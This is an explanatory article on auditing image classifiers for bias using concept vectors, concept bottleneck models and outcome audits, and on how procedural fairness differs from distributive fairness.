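Projection can move an image's activations far outside the range the network was trained on. In the earlier layer, where both activations have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, suppose "grass" is at (11, 9) and an image is at (12, 9). Projecting the raw activations gives about (0.4, −0.5), roughly five standard deviations below the mean on both. The decision may then change because the later layers can't process such an unusual input properly. Aligning the activations first, as ESCAPE does for its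 cosines, avoids this. The image becomes (1, −0.5), projection gives (0.25, 0.25), and converting back gives (10.5, 10.5), which is close to an average image.

Projection can also remove more than the concept. Suppose glasses shift the activations along (1, 0), age shifts them along (0, 1), and the classifier uses only the second activation. If most of the example pictures of glasses show older people, the estimated "eyeglasses" vector might be (0.6, 0.8). Projecting this vector out of an older face's activations, (0, 1), gives (−0.48, 0.36), so the face's score falls from 1 to 0.36 even though glasses don't affect the classifier's score. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the general rule that if two directions of length 1 have a cosine of *ρ*, removing one leaves the other with a squared length of 1 − *ρ*². A different linear map can remove one direction and keep the other intact, but the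 closer the two are, the more it can amplify other activations.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) used projection to stop image classifiers from relying on artificial marks in their training images. With ordinary concept vectors, the projection also suppressed related concepts, so accuracy on images without the marks dropped significantly. Accuracy dropped less with vectors adjusted to overlap less.

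*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, a projection meant to remove a concept can destroy the feature a classifier needs for its main task and leave the concept untouched. This can happen when the linear classifier that defined the concept vector relied on the main feature. For instance, if a "stethoscope" vector mostly represents "doctor", removing it will change many "doctor" decisions even if stethoscopes play no part in them.

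A projection can also remove too little. A network may encode glasses along several directions, so its decision may still depend on glasses even if removing one direction doesn't change it. Some methods repeat the projection until no linear classifier can detect the concept. But *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) notes that such methods also remove information the task needs, and that earlier attempts to keep this information no longer guaranteed that the concept was gone. An auditor can at least compare the effect of removing the concept's direction with the effect of removing random directions and directions for unrelated concepts.

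### ESCAPE's repair results

Ahn and colleagues use projection to repair a classifier. They take the training images that best match a concept, remove the concept from their activations, and report the accuracy before and after. They don't describe the step between removing the concept and measuring accuracy again, but presumably they retrain the later layers on the changed activations. As a baseline, they do the same with random images.

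| Data | Concept and class | Images changed | Reduction in disparity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, skewed | Grass, dog | 200 | 50.7% | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| | Person, dog | 100 | 13% | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| | Random images | 200 | – | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| Cats and dogs, original | Grass, dog | 400 | 10.9% | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| | Cage, cat | 200 | 12.9% | 0.880 | 0.887 |
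| | Random images | 200 | – | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| CelebA | Smiling, female | 300 | 19.7% | 0.906 | 0.910 |
| | Eyeglasses, male | 600 | 41.7% | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| | Random images | 300 | – | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| Pascal VOC | Straight, aeroplane | 50 | 49.6% | 0.813 | 0.820 |
| | Random images | 50 | – | 0.813 | 0.811 |

Projection reduces the disparity whether or not the classifier uses grass. It sets the cosine between an image and the concept to zero, and the images that match "grass" best are mostly dogs, so changing them lowers the total for dogs.

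The accuracies are more informative. All seven repairs raised accuracy and all four random baselines lowered it, which fits the idea that the concepts had misled the classifiers. But most of the gains are tiny. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 percentage points for "eyeglasses", and Ahn and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor the size of the test set. The baseline also changed only half as many images as the repair for "eyeglasses" and for "grass" in the original data. The concepts were also favourable choices, because the ones for the skewed data were those that participants in the user study had picked most often, and the researchers picked the others after looking at ESCAPE's plot of how far projection would reduce the disparity.

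For a fairness audit, the main problem is that the table gives only overall accuracy. If half of the test pictures show women, accuracy could rise by 2 points for men and fall by 1 point for women, and overall accuracy would still rise by half a point. The researchers show examples of women with glasses whom the classifier labeled as men, but don't report whether the repair helped such women.

The formula for the remaining disparity also contains an error. Ahn and colleagues print it as

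remaining bias ratio = 1 − (disparity after − disparity before) / (disparity before)

If the disparity halves from 100 to 50, the formula gives 1 − (−50/100) = 1.5, and if the disparity disappears, it gives 2. But the paper describes a chart in which the ratio starts at 1.0 and decreases as the user changes more images. That fits the disparity after the repair divided by the disparity before it, which gives 0.5 and 0 in these two cases. Changing the first minus sign to a plus corrects the formula.

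This kind of repair may also not last. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that a network may learn a new representation in which the unwanted cue no longer lies along the concept vector. The projection would then no longer remove the cue.

### The gradient probe

All the tests so far require the auditor to name the concept first. Vitry and colleagues start from a classifier's mistakes and look for the concepts that would correct them. Their method needs images with correct class labels but no labels for groups or concepts, and it leaves the network unchanged.

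For the class "waterbird", the method collects the images that the network labels "waterbird" and cuts them into patches. It takes each patch's activations at a layer where no activation is negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds ten concept vectors whose weighted sums approximately reproduce each patch's activations. The weights can't be negative, so a concept is either present to some degree or absent. On Waterbirds, one vector might respond to birds and another to the sea.

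They then examine two kinds of mistake: waterbirds that the network calls landbirds (false negatives) and landbirds that it calls waterbirds (false positives). For each misclassified image, they compute how the activations would have to change to make the correct label more likely, and move them one step in that direction:

*a*′ = *a* − *d* × ∇*L*(*a*)

Here *L* is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and *d* is the size of the step. They compare which concepts are present before and after the step.

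A waterbird that the network gets wrong still looks like a waterbird, but it usually has no water behind it. If the network relies on water, the step will tend to add the sea concept. In a landbird that the network takes for a waterbird, the step will tend to remove it. The score of a concept is the average of two differences:

score = ½ × [ (share of false negatives with the concept after the step − share before) + (share of false positives with the concept before the step − share after) ]

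Suppose the step raises the share of false negatives that contain the sea concept from 20% to 90%, and lowers the share of false positives that contain it from 90% to 30%. The concept's score is ½ × (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as a bias if its score exceeds 0.55.

To test whether these concepts matter, they subtracted them from the activations of test images, rescaled the result to its original length and let the network classify it. As a control, they removed the same number of concepts at random. The table gives the accuracy for the worst combination of class and group, with the spread over ten runs:

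| Dataset | Unchanged network | Bias concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 ± 1.5% | 63.8 ± 4.0% | 43.7 ± 8.5% |
| CelebA | 43.4 ± 2.5% | 53.8 ± 4.1% | 45.4 ± 17.9% |

On Waterbirds, the improvement of 17.9 points is far larger than random removal achieved on average, so the network did rely on these concepts. On CelebA, the improvement over the unchanged network is 10.4 points, but the results of random removal varied so much that the advantage over random removal could be due to chance. Training methods that use group labels do much better, reaching 81–93% on these benchmarks.

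The gain on CelebA may also have a simpler explanation. Removing concepts that support "not blond" will make the network answer "blond" more often, which helps blond men whether or not those concepts have anything to do with gender. This fits the other results, in which accuracy on the worse of the two classes, presumably "blond", rose from 81.3% to 86.4% while overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.9%. An auditor could check by making the original network answer "blond" as often as the edited one and seeing how much of the gain remains.

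On handwritten digits where colour was the misleading cue, the method found concepts that matched the colours, but removing them lowered the worst accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the network represents colour and shape along overlapping directions, so removing one damages the other. Networks trained on digits without a misleading colour still had, on average, between one and two concepts above the 0.55 threshold, so a score above it does not by itself prove bias.

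### When the classifier's concepts don't match gender

On Waterbirds, the high-scoring concepts matched the known cue well, with vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. On CelebA, they matched the annotated gender only weakly. Vitry and colleagues measured the match with a correlation coefficient for yes/no variables, which is 0 if two variables are unrelated and 1 or −1 if one determines the other. Its absolute value averaged 0.16 for the bias concepts and 0.12 for the rest, and no concept exceeded 0.4. The concepts included hair shape and length, lips, eye make-up, foreheads and dark backgrounds.

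The method may partly explain this result, since a small patch of a face can't show everything that makes a person look male or female. But the result also points to a weakness in any audit that treats gender as a single concept. Suppose an auditor builds a "gender" vector, removes it from the activations and finds that the predictions for blond hair barely change. The auditor would report that the classifier doesn't use gender, but the classifier may still do worse on blond men because it relies on hair length, lips and make-up, each of which only partly coincides with gender.

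It is therefore safer for the auditor to compare error rates between gender groups and use the classifier's mistakes to choose which concepts to test. The auditor still needs the gender labels, because a list of concepts such as "lips, dark background, forehead" doesn't show who is affected. The gradient probe also needs enough mistakes, so if the classifier is very accurate, the auditor may have to collect difficult pictures first.

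### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from these scores alone, usually with a single linear layer. With a linear layer, the contribution of "stethoscope" to the score for "doctor" is its concept score multiplied by a weight that anyone can look up. A user can also change a concept simply by overwriting its score. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests models this way, replacing predicted concepts with their true values and recording how accuracy changes.

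The difficulty is leakage, where a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose a model scores "stethoscope" at 0.90 for men who wear one and 0.85 for women who wear one. Both scores correctly indicate a stethoscope, but they also differ by gender, and the final layer can use that difference.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by its effect on accuracy. If a perfect predictor could reach 80% using the true concepts and the model reaches 85% using its own concept scores, the extra 5 points must come from information that the concept names don't describe. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) instead calculates how much more information a predicted concept carries about the class than its true value does. In one comparison, this difference was 0.052 for a standard model and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant. Another design scored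 close to zero, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of the concepts. An auditor should therefore check that the model bases its decision on the concepts before relying on a low leakage score.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding every concept score to yes or no as a remedy. Rounding would remove the difference between 0.90 and 0.85, but it usually lowers accuracy, and a pattern of yes/no answers across many concepts can still reveal gender.

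Researchers disagree about how harmful leakage is. Overwriting a score with its true value also deletes any other information the model stored in it, so a correct intervention can make the prediction worse. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) adds that leakage is more likely when the list of concepts doesn't fully describe the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that a leaky model can still respond well to interventions if it stores the information about each concept separately. This defence concerns accuracy and the ability to intervene, so leakage that it treats as harmless could still be unfair if the extra information is a person's gender.

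### Gender leakage in a bottleneck model

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* tested whether a bottleneck reduces gender bias in practice. The researchers used 20,792 pictures of people performing 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling. A language model proposed the concepts, CLIP scored each picture for them, and a linear layer predicted the activity. They compared this model with an ordinary network on top of CLIP, using the measure of bias amplification that allows for random errors:

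| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Bottleneck that keeps only the highest concept scores | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| The same, with training against gender cues | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Sending the decision through named concepts, most of which have nothing to do with gender, reduced amplification by only half a point.

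For one picture of a person frying food, the largest contributions to the correct answer came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But 332 concepts contributed, and the 307 smallest together contributed about as much as the top eight. When the researchers kept only the top 25, the prediction changed to "cooking". An auditor who read only the top of the list would have found a convincing explanation, but those concepts were not enough to produce the decision.

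A concept's name was also a poor guide to what the concept revealed about gender. When the researchers trained the model to predict gender instead of activity, the ten concepts that counted most towards "male" included "clay" and "a mat" as well as "a necktie", and those for "female" included "a goal" and "a mixer" as well as "a blouse".

They then removed the 46 concepts that a language model had rated as most gendered and retrained the final layer. Fairness didn't improve, apparently because the new model picked up gender from the remaining concepts. Setting the same concepts to zero in the old model, without retraining, lowered amplification by 0.3 points. Doing this with the 50 concepts that best predicted gender lowered it by 0.5 points. Each of these two changes reduced accuracy by about 0.6 points.

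Limiting the number of concepts per picture worked better and required no gender labels. The largest reduction came from also training a second model that predicts the person's gender from the classifier's output, while the classifier is trained to make that prediction difficult. Together, the two changes reduced amplification by 28% compared with the ordinary network. Adding the second model to the ordinary network also reduced its amplification, from 8.68% to 7.21%, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on having named concepts.

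## When relying on different concepts is unfair

Suppose an auditor adds a stethoscope to pictures of people in white coats. The label changes to "doctor" for many of the women but few of the men, because the classifier had already labeled most of the men doctors. This shows that the classifier relies more on stethoscopes for women. Calling this unfair also requires the moral premise that a classifier should classify people from different groups on the same grounds.

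### The case for procedural fairness

Philosophers and psychologists distinguish distributive fairness, which concerns outcomes, from procedural fairness, which concerns how decisions are made. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) call a model procedurally fair between groups if it follows a similar decision process for similar members of each group.

A model can reach the same decision for two people but reason about them unfairly. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the example of two loan applicants who differ only in their group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more strongly in favour of the other. An auditor who compares approval rates will find no difference.

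Relying on different concepts can be unfair even when both applicants get the loan. If the next two applicants have larger debts, the model may reject only one of them. Similarly, suppose a classifier labels any man in a white coat a doctor, but labels a woman a doctor only if she wears both a coat and a stethoscope. If every doctor wears a coat and 95% of the women doctors in the audit set also wear a stethoscope, the classifier recognises 100% of the men and 95% of the women. In a hospital where only half of the women doctors wear a stethoscope, it recognises 50% of them. An auditor could have predicted this drop from the audit set by measuring how much the classifier relied on the stethoscope for women and for men.

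Other arguments for procedural fairness don't depend on future outcomes. One is that a woman in a coat gets a different label from a man on the same evidence, however well women do on average. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which people were more willing to support an unfair outcome if they felt the process was fair.

Mougan and colleagues connect equal treatment with the political philosophy of Friedman and Nozick, for whom it matters independently of outcomes. The version of their paper in Ferrara's thesis gives blind peer review as an example. Reviewers who don't know an author's country can judge a paper only on its merits, so they treat countries equally even if acceptance rates differ.

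However, their formal definition is stricter than blind review because it requires that contributions not depend on the group. If German papers were better on average than British ones, blind reviewers would give German papers more credit for quality, which would violate the definition. Mougan and colleagues leave it to the social sciences and the public to decide which ideal of fairness should guide policy.

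The survey's own definition is closer to blind review:

P(explanation | relevant features, group *a*) = P(explanation | relevant features, group *b*)

The explanations of the model's decisions must not depend on group membership when people have the same task-relevant features. Blind reviewers satisfy this condition because they evaluate equally good papers alike. To apply the condition, an auditor has to decide which features are relevant to the task.

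### Signs that look different on dark and light skin

Redness of the skin (erythema) is harder to see on dark skin, where inflammation often looks violet. A good classifier might therefore rely on redness for light skin and on other signs for dark skin. One objection to procedural fairness is that it would count such a classifier as unfair for relying on different concepts, even though the disease looks different in the two groups.

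But the same gap can arise because people overlook a sign. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined SkinCon, a collection of skin images in which experts marked clinical concepts. Within the same disease, the odds that an image was labelled "erythema" (redness) were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. At that ratio, if annotators record redness on 60% of the light-skin images of a disease, they record it on about 20% of the dark-skin images. Labels for darkened and lightened patches were more common on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. "Papule" and "scale", which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

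A model trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema, although it was never given the patients' skin type. Li and colleagues think the gap in erythema most plausibly reflects what annotators can see in a photograph. The gaps in pigmentation may be partly real, since pigment changes after inflammation are more common in darker skin.

They used captions by other dermatologists to check whether annotators had overlooked erythema (redness) on dark skin. If they had, the captions should mention redness more often in the dark-skin images without the label. The odds ratio was 0.93, but with only 109 images its confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 1.81, so the check was inconclusive. The dermatologists had also seen the same photographs, so they could have missed the same signs.

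Software that looks for wrong labels did not help either. Three such methods ranked likely omissions of erythema with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.65. A baseline that used only the frequency of the label in each disease, not the image, reached 0.72. One method flagged existing erythema labels as suspicious about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin. Removing the flagged labels would have widened the gap.

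An auditor can't decide from the images and their labels alone whether a difference is relevant. In medicine, the additional evidence could come from in-person examinations or biopsies.

### When the same concept is a poorer guide for one group

Relying on the same concept for every group can also do harm. Suppose redness is visible in 80% of inflammation cases on light skin but only 40% of those on dark skin, and a classifier reports inflammation whenever it detects redness. It applies the same rule to everyone, but it misses 20% of cases on light skin and 60% of those on dark skin.

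*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar problem with tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Tools that ignore gender tend to overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men, so courts may jail women who are much less likely to reoffend than their scores suggest. Adding gender as an input usually corrects the estimates, but the law may forbid this, or the public may reject it.

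Some of these corrections would be unfair under the survey's definition, because it excludes the protected attribute and its proxies from the relevant features. If skin tone is the protected attribute, a classifier that gives faint redness more weight on dark skin is unfair by that definition, even if it diagnoses those patients better.

A defender of the definition could reply that the auditor has chosen the wrong concept. A classifier could apply the same rule to everyone by looking for skin that differs in colour from the skin around it. This is a good reply if such a concept works equally well for both groups. If none does, the developer has to choose between using the same process for both groups and having similar error rates. For a diagnosis, the error rates seem more important, because using the same process doesn't help a patient whose disease is missed.

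### Base rates

Another objection is that a condition may be more common in one group. Suppose 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men carry a disease. A visible sign appears in 75% of carriers and 25% of non-carriers, regardless of gender.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers among people with the sign | 30 of 45 (67%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Carriers among people without the sign | 10 of 55 (18%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

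The sign is equally informative for both groups because it triples the odds of being a carrier, from 40/60 to 120/60 for women and from 20/80 to 60/80 for men. The difference in base rates therefore justifies using different starting odds for women and men, but not giving the sign a different weight.

A common way of measuring reliance would still show a gap, because the sign raises the estimated probability by 48 percentage points for women and 35 for men. If the classifier reports a carrier whenever the probability exceeds 50%, adding the sign changes the decision for every woman and for no man. The gap in measured reliance disappears in this example when the score is the logarithm of the odds, so an auditor who finds such a gap should check whether it remains with that score.

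The error rates differ even more, because the classifier finds 75% of the carriers among women and none among men. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) nevertheless defends a single threshold on risk estimates as the rule that maximises utility. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, any test must give estimates that are systematically too high or too low for one gender, or give a higher average risk to either the healthy people or the carriers of one gender. In the example, the estimates are accurate, but healthy women get an average risk of 30% and healthy men 16%.

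Base rates are a weaker justification with classifiers of everyday photographs, because the share of women among pictures of doctors depends on whom photographers and editors choose to show. A classifier that treats being a woman as evidence against "doctor" may be accurate on average, but it needs more evidence to label a woman a doctor than to label a man one.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied how people judge such differences by asking 85 participants about a fictional system for detecting cancer. In one example, a model trained only on "Race A" was 88% accurate and a model trained only on "Race B" was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three systems trained on both races. One was 88% accurate for both races, one was 83% accurate for both, and one was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B.

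Participants preferred systems with equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate, but when the separate models' accuracies differed by ten points, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. This is surprising because a system with 88% accuracy for everyone is more accurate for one race and no less accurate for the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original accuracies as a reference point.

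The amount of training data also mattered. When the race with the higher accuracy also had more data, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When it had less data, participants mostly rated the system that kept the difference significantly higher, perhaps because they attributed the gap to the difficulty of the task. (The abstract suggests the opposite pattern, but the detailed results and the discussion agree on this one.)

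The study provides limited evidence about base rates because it used accuracy as a substitute for them. Most participants had a technical background, and the final sample included only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey. The results suggest that people with technical backgrounds don't equate fairness with equal accuracy, but a majority opinion doesn't show that unequal accuracy is fair.

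### Four hard cases

The table describes four imaginary classifiers. The percentages are the shares of doctors, or of patients with inflamed skin, that each one recognises.

| Classifier | How it decides | Gap in reliance | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stethoscope rule | A man needs a coat; a woman needs a coat and a stethoscope | Yes | 95% of women, 100% of men |
| Skin rule | Redness counts on light skin, violet patches on dark skin | Yes | 80% of both groups |
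| Hair rule | Long hair counts against "doctor" for everyone | No | 60% of women, 95% of men |
| Equipment rule | Medical equipment counts equally for everyone | No | 90% of both groups |

The stethoscope rule is unfair even though its error rates are close, because a missing stethoscope is no better evidence against a woman than against a man. The skin rule relies on different concepts for dark and light skin, but that difference makes its results equal. It is fair if independent diagnoses confirm that violet patches indicate inflammation on dark skin as reliably as redness does on light skin. If the only support comes from labels like those in SkinCon, it is unclear whether the rule is fair.

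The hair rule gives long hair the same weight for everyone, so sensitivity scores show no difference between women and men. But if 80% of women doctors and 10% of men doctors have long hair, and the rule causes the classifier to mislabel half of those with long hair, it misses 40% of the women and 5% of the men. Hair length is irrelevant to whether someone is a doctor, yet relying on it harms women more. The gap in association scores is informative here because it shows which group more often has the feature that causes the errors.

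A cue can also be objectionable even if it burdens both groups equally. *FairLens* (2026) tests whether models make consequential judgments about people that a picture of a face can't support, or abstain as they should. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), a survey about predicting crime, participants judged whether it was fair to use features such as the arrests of a defendant's friends. Their judgments drew on eight properties of the features, but the two concerned with discrimination did not significantly predict whether participants considered a feature fair. People can therefore find a feature unfair for reasons that comparing groups would not reveal.

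A classifier can also be unfair when the gaps between groups cancel out across concepts. Suppose a classifier needs two points to call someone a doctor. A coat gives a man two points and a woman one, while a stethoscope gives a man one and a woman two. If half the doctors in each group have only a coat and the others have only a stethoscope, the classifier recognises half of each group, and the average gap over the two concepts is zero. But among doctors with only a coat, it accepts the men and rejects the women.

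Ferrara warns that equal outcomes can hide biased reasoning in such cases. In the worked example by Mougan and colleagues, by contrast, the model adds up the same two features in the same way for everyone, and only the groups' inputs differ. An auditor should therefore check whether the model's rule changes with the group before treating contributions that cancel out as unfair.

The equipment rule has neither a gap nor apparent unfairness, but it is hard to show that this is true of a real classifier. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that no method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. A developer could build a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's test cases and unfairly elsewhere. Concept vectors use the network's internal activations, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly. But an auditor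 who uses them still never observes the same person as a member of both groups.

When a classifier relies on a concept more for one group than for another, an auditor is entitled to ask the developer why, and to expect evidence that the difference is relevant. The gap doesn't justify removing it straight away, since that would make the skin rule worse for people with dark skin. If there is no gap, the auditor can conclude only that the classifier uses that concept in the same way for both groups, which is also true of the hair rule.

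### Outcome audits with FACET and Visual Genome

An outcome audit compares how well a model works for different groups without asking why. For Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, expert annotators labelled 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs. The labels cover 52 occupations and pastimes, as well as perceived gender presentation, skin tone, age group and visible attributes such as hair type and eyewear. For each class, the audit computes

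disparity = recall in group 1 − recall in group 2

where recall is, for example, the share of nurses whom a model recognises as nurses. Equal performance gives a disparity of 0.

CLIP's recall was 21.7 percentage points higher for dancers whom annotators perceived as more feminine than for those they perceived as more masculine, and 12.9 points higher for nurses. For gardeners, recall was 16.4 points higher for those perceived as more masculine than for those perceived as more feminine. Gustafson and colleagues present these as some of the largest gaps among the 52 classes and give no confidence intervals, so chance may have inflated them.

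They also tested a detector that draws a box around each person. When a rough box was enough, it found 98.4% of the people with the lightest skin tone and 96.5% of those with the darkest. When the box had to fit closely, the figures were 85.0% and 80.4%.

In the same year, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, compared CLIP, the object detector Detic, and LSeg, which assigns a label to every pixel, on 408 kinds of object in Visual Genome. For many objects, all three models did better on pictures of the same gender. For example, all three recognised neckties better in pictures of men. These gaps did not show in the average over all objects. But the study measured average precision, so some of the gaps may only reflect how common an object is in each gender's pictures.

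Detic and LSeg also differed between genders in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A detector is well calibrated at a confidence of 0.8 if 80% of its necktie detections with that confidence are correct. If it is too confident for men and not confident enough for women, a single confidence threshold will miss more of the women's neckties. Hall and colleagues measured the size of the mismatch but not its direction, so their results don't show which group a single threshold would disadvantage.

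The models in these audits are now several years old, but researchers still use the photographs. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked newer models whether FACET photographs showed a person of a given gender and occupation, and replaced activations to find the layers responsible for gender bias. In LLaVA-1.5, the effect grew steadily through the language layers but stayed flat through the image layers. An auditor who compared concept scores only in the image layers could therefore miss much of the bias in the answers.

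### Why an auditor needs both kinds of evidence

An outcome audit can reveal harm from an unsuspected cue, but it doesn't identify the cue. CLIP's gap for gardeners could come from clothing, tools, backgrounds or the people themselves, and changing these one at a time would narrow down the cause. A concept audit can reveal differences that have not yet led to unequal errors, as with the stethoscope rule.

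Evidence about a model's reasoning and evidence about its outcomes can conflict even in a controlled experiment. Wang and colleagues trained a network on a Dutch dataset of 60,420 people, using only nine features that were weakly correlated with sex. They then matched 100 pairs of similar women and men and compared the features' contributions to the predictions. They found no sign of different reasoning (p = 1.000). But the rate of positive predictions still differed between women and men by 14.0 percentage points, and the true positive rate by 10.2 points. Both gaps exceed the researchers' 10-point limit for fair outcomes. The results can conflict because matching similar people removes many of the differences between women and men that the outcome measures include.

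Correcting unfair outcomes can make a model's decision process unfair. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) found that training a model for equal outcomes made its decision process favour the disadvantaged group, which offset the advantage that the data gave the other group. Training for an equal process removed bias from the process and made outcomes fairer. If a model trained for equal outcomes relies on concepts differently across groups, an auditor should find out whether the developer intended the difference.

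### Who chooses the concepts

Concept audits can themselves be unfair, because someone has to define the concepts. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, TCAV is fair only if its user-defined concepts represent all groups and are meaningful to them. The survey adds that the choice of concepts reflects cultural and social assumptions that can disadvantage some groups.

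The study reports no experiment on this point, but other studies provide examples. Hall and colleagues found that the label "necktie" in Visual Genome also covers hair ties and halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck. In SkinCon, a vector for "erythema" would mostly represent inflammation as it looks on light skin. An auditor might then report that a classifier relies less on erythema for dark skin when it actually relies on a violet form of inflammation that the vector doesn't capture.

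Testing the vector against the same labels would not reveal the problem, because the labels omit the same cases. The survey recommends involving people from the affected groups in designing explanations and in checking whether those people can understand and contest them. For skin images, Li and colleagues suggest that annotation guidelines describe how each colour sign appears on dark skin, and that researchers report how labelling differs between skin tones for every concept.
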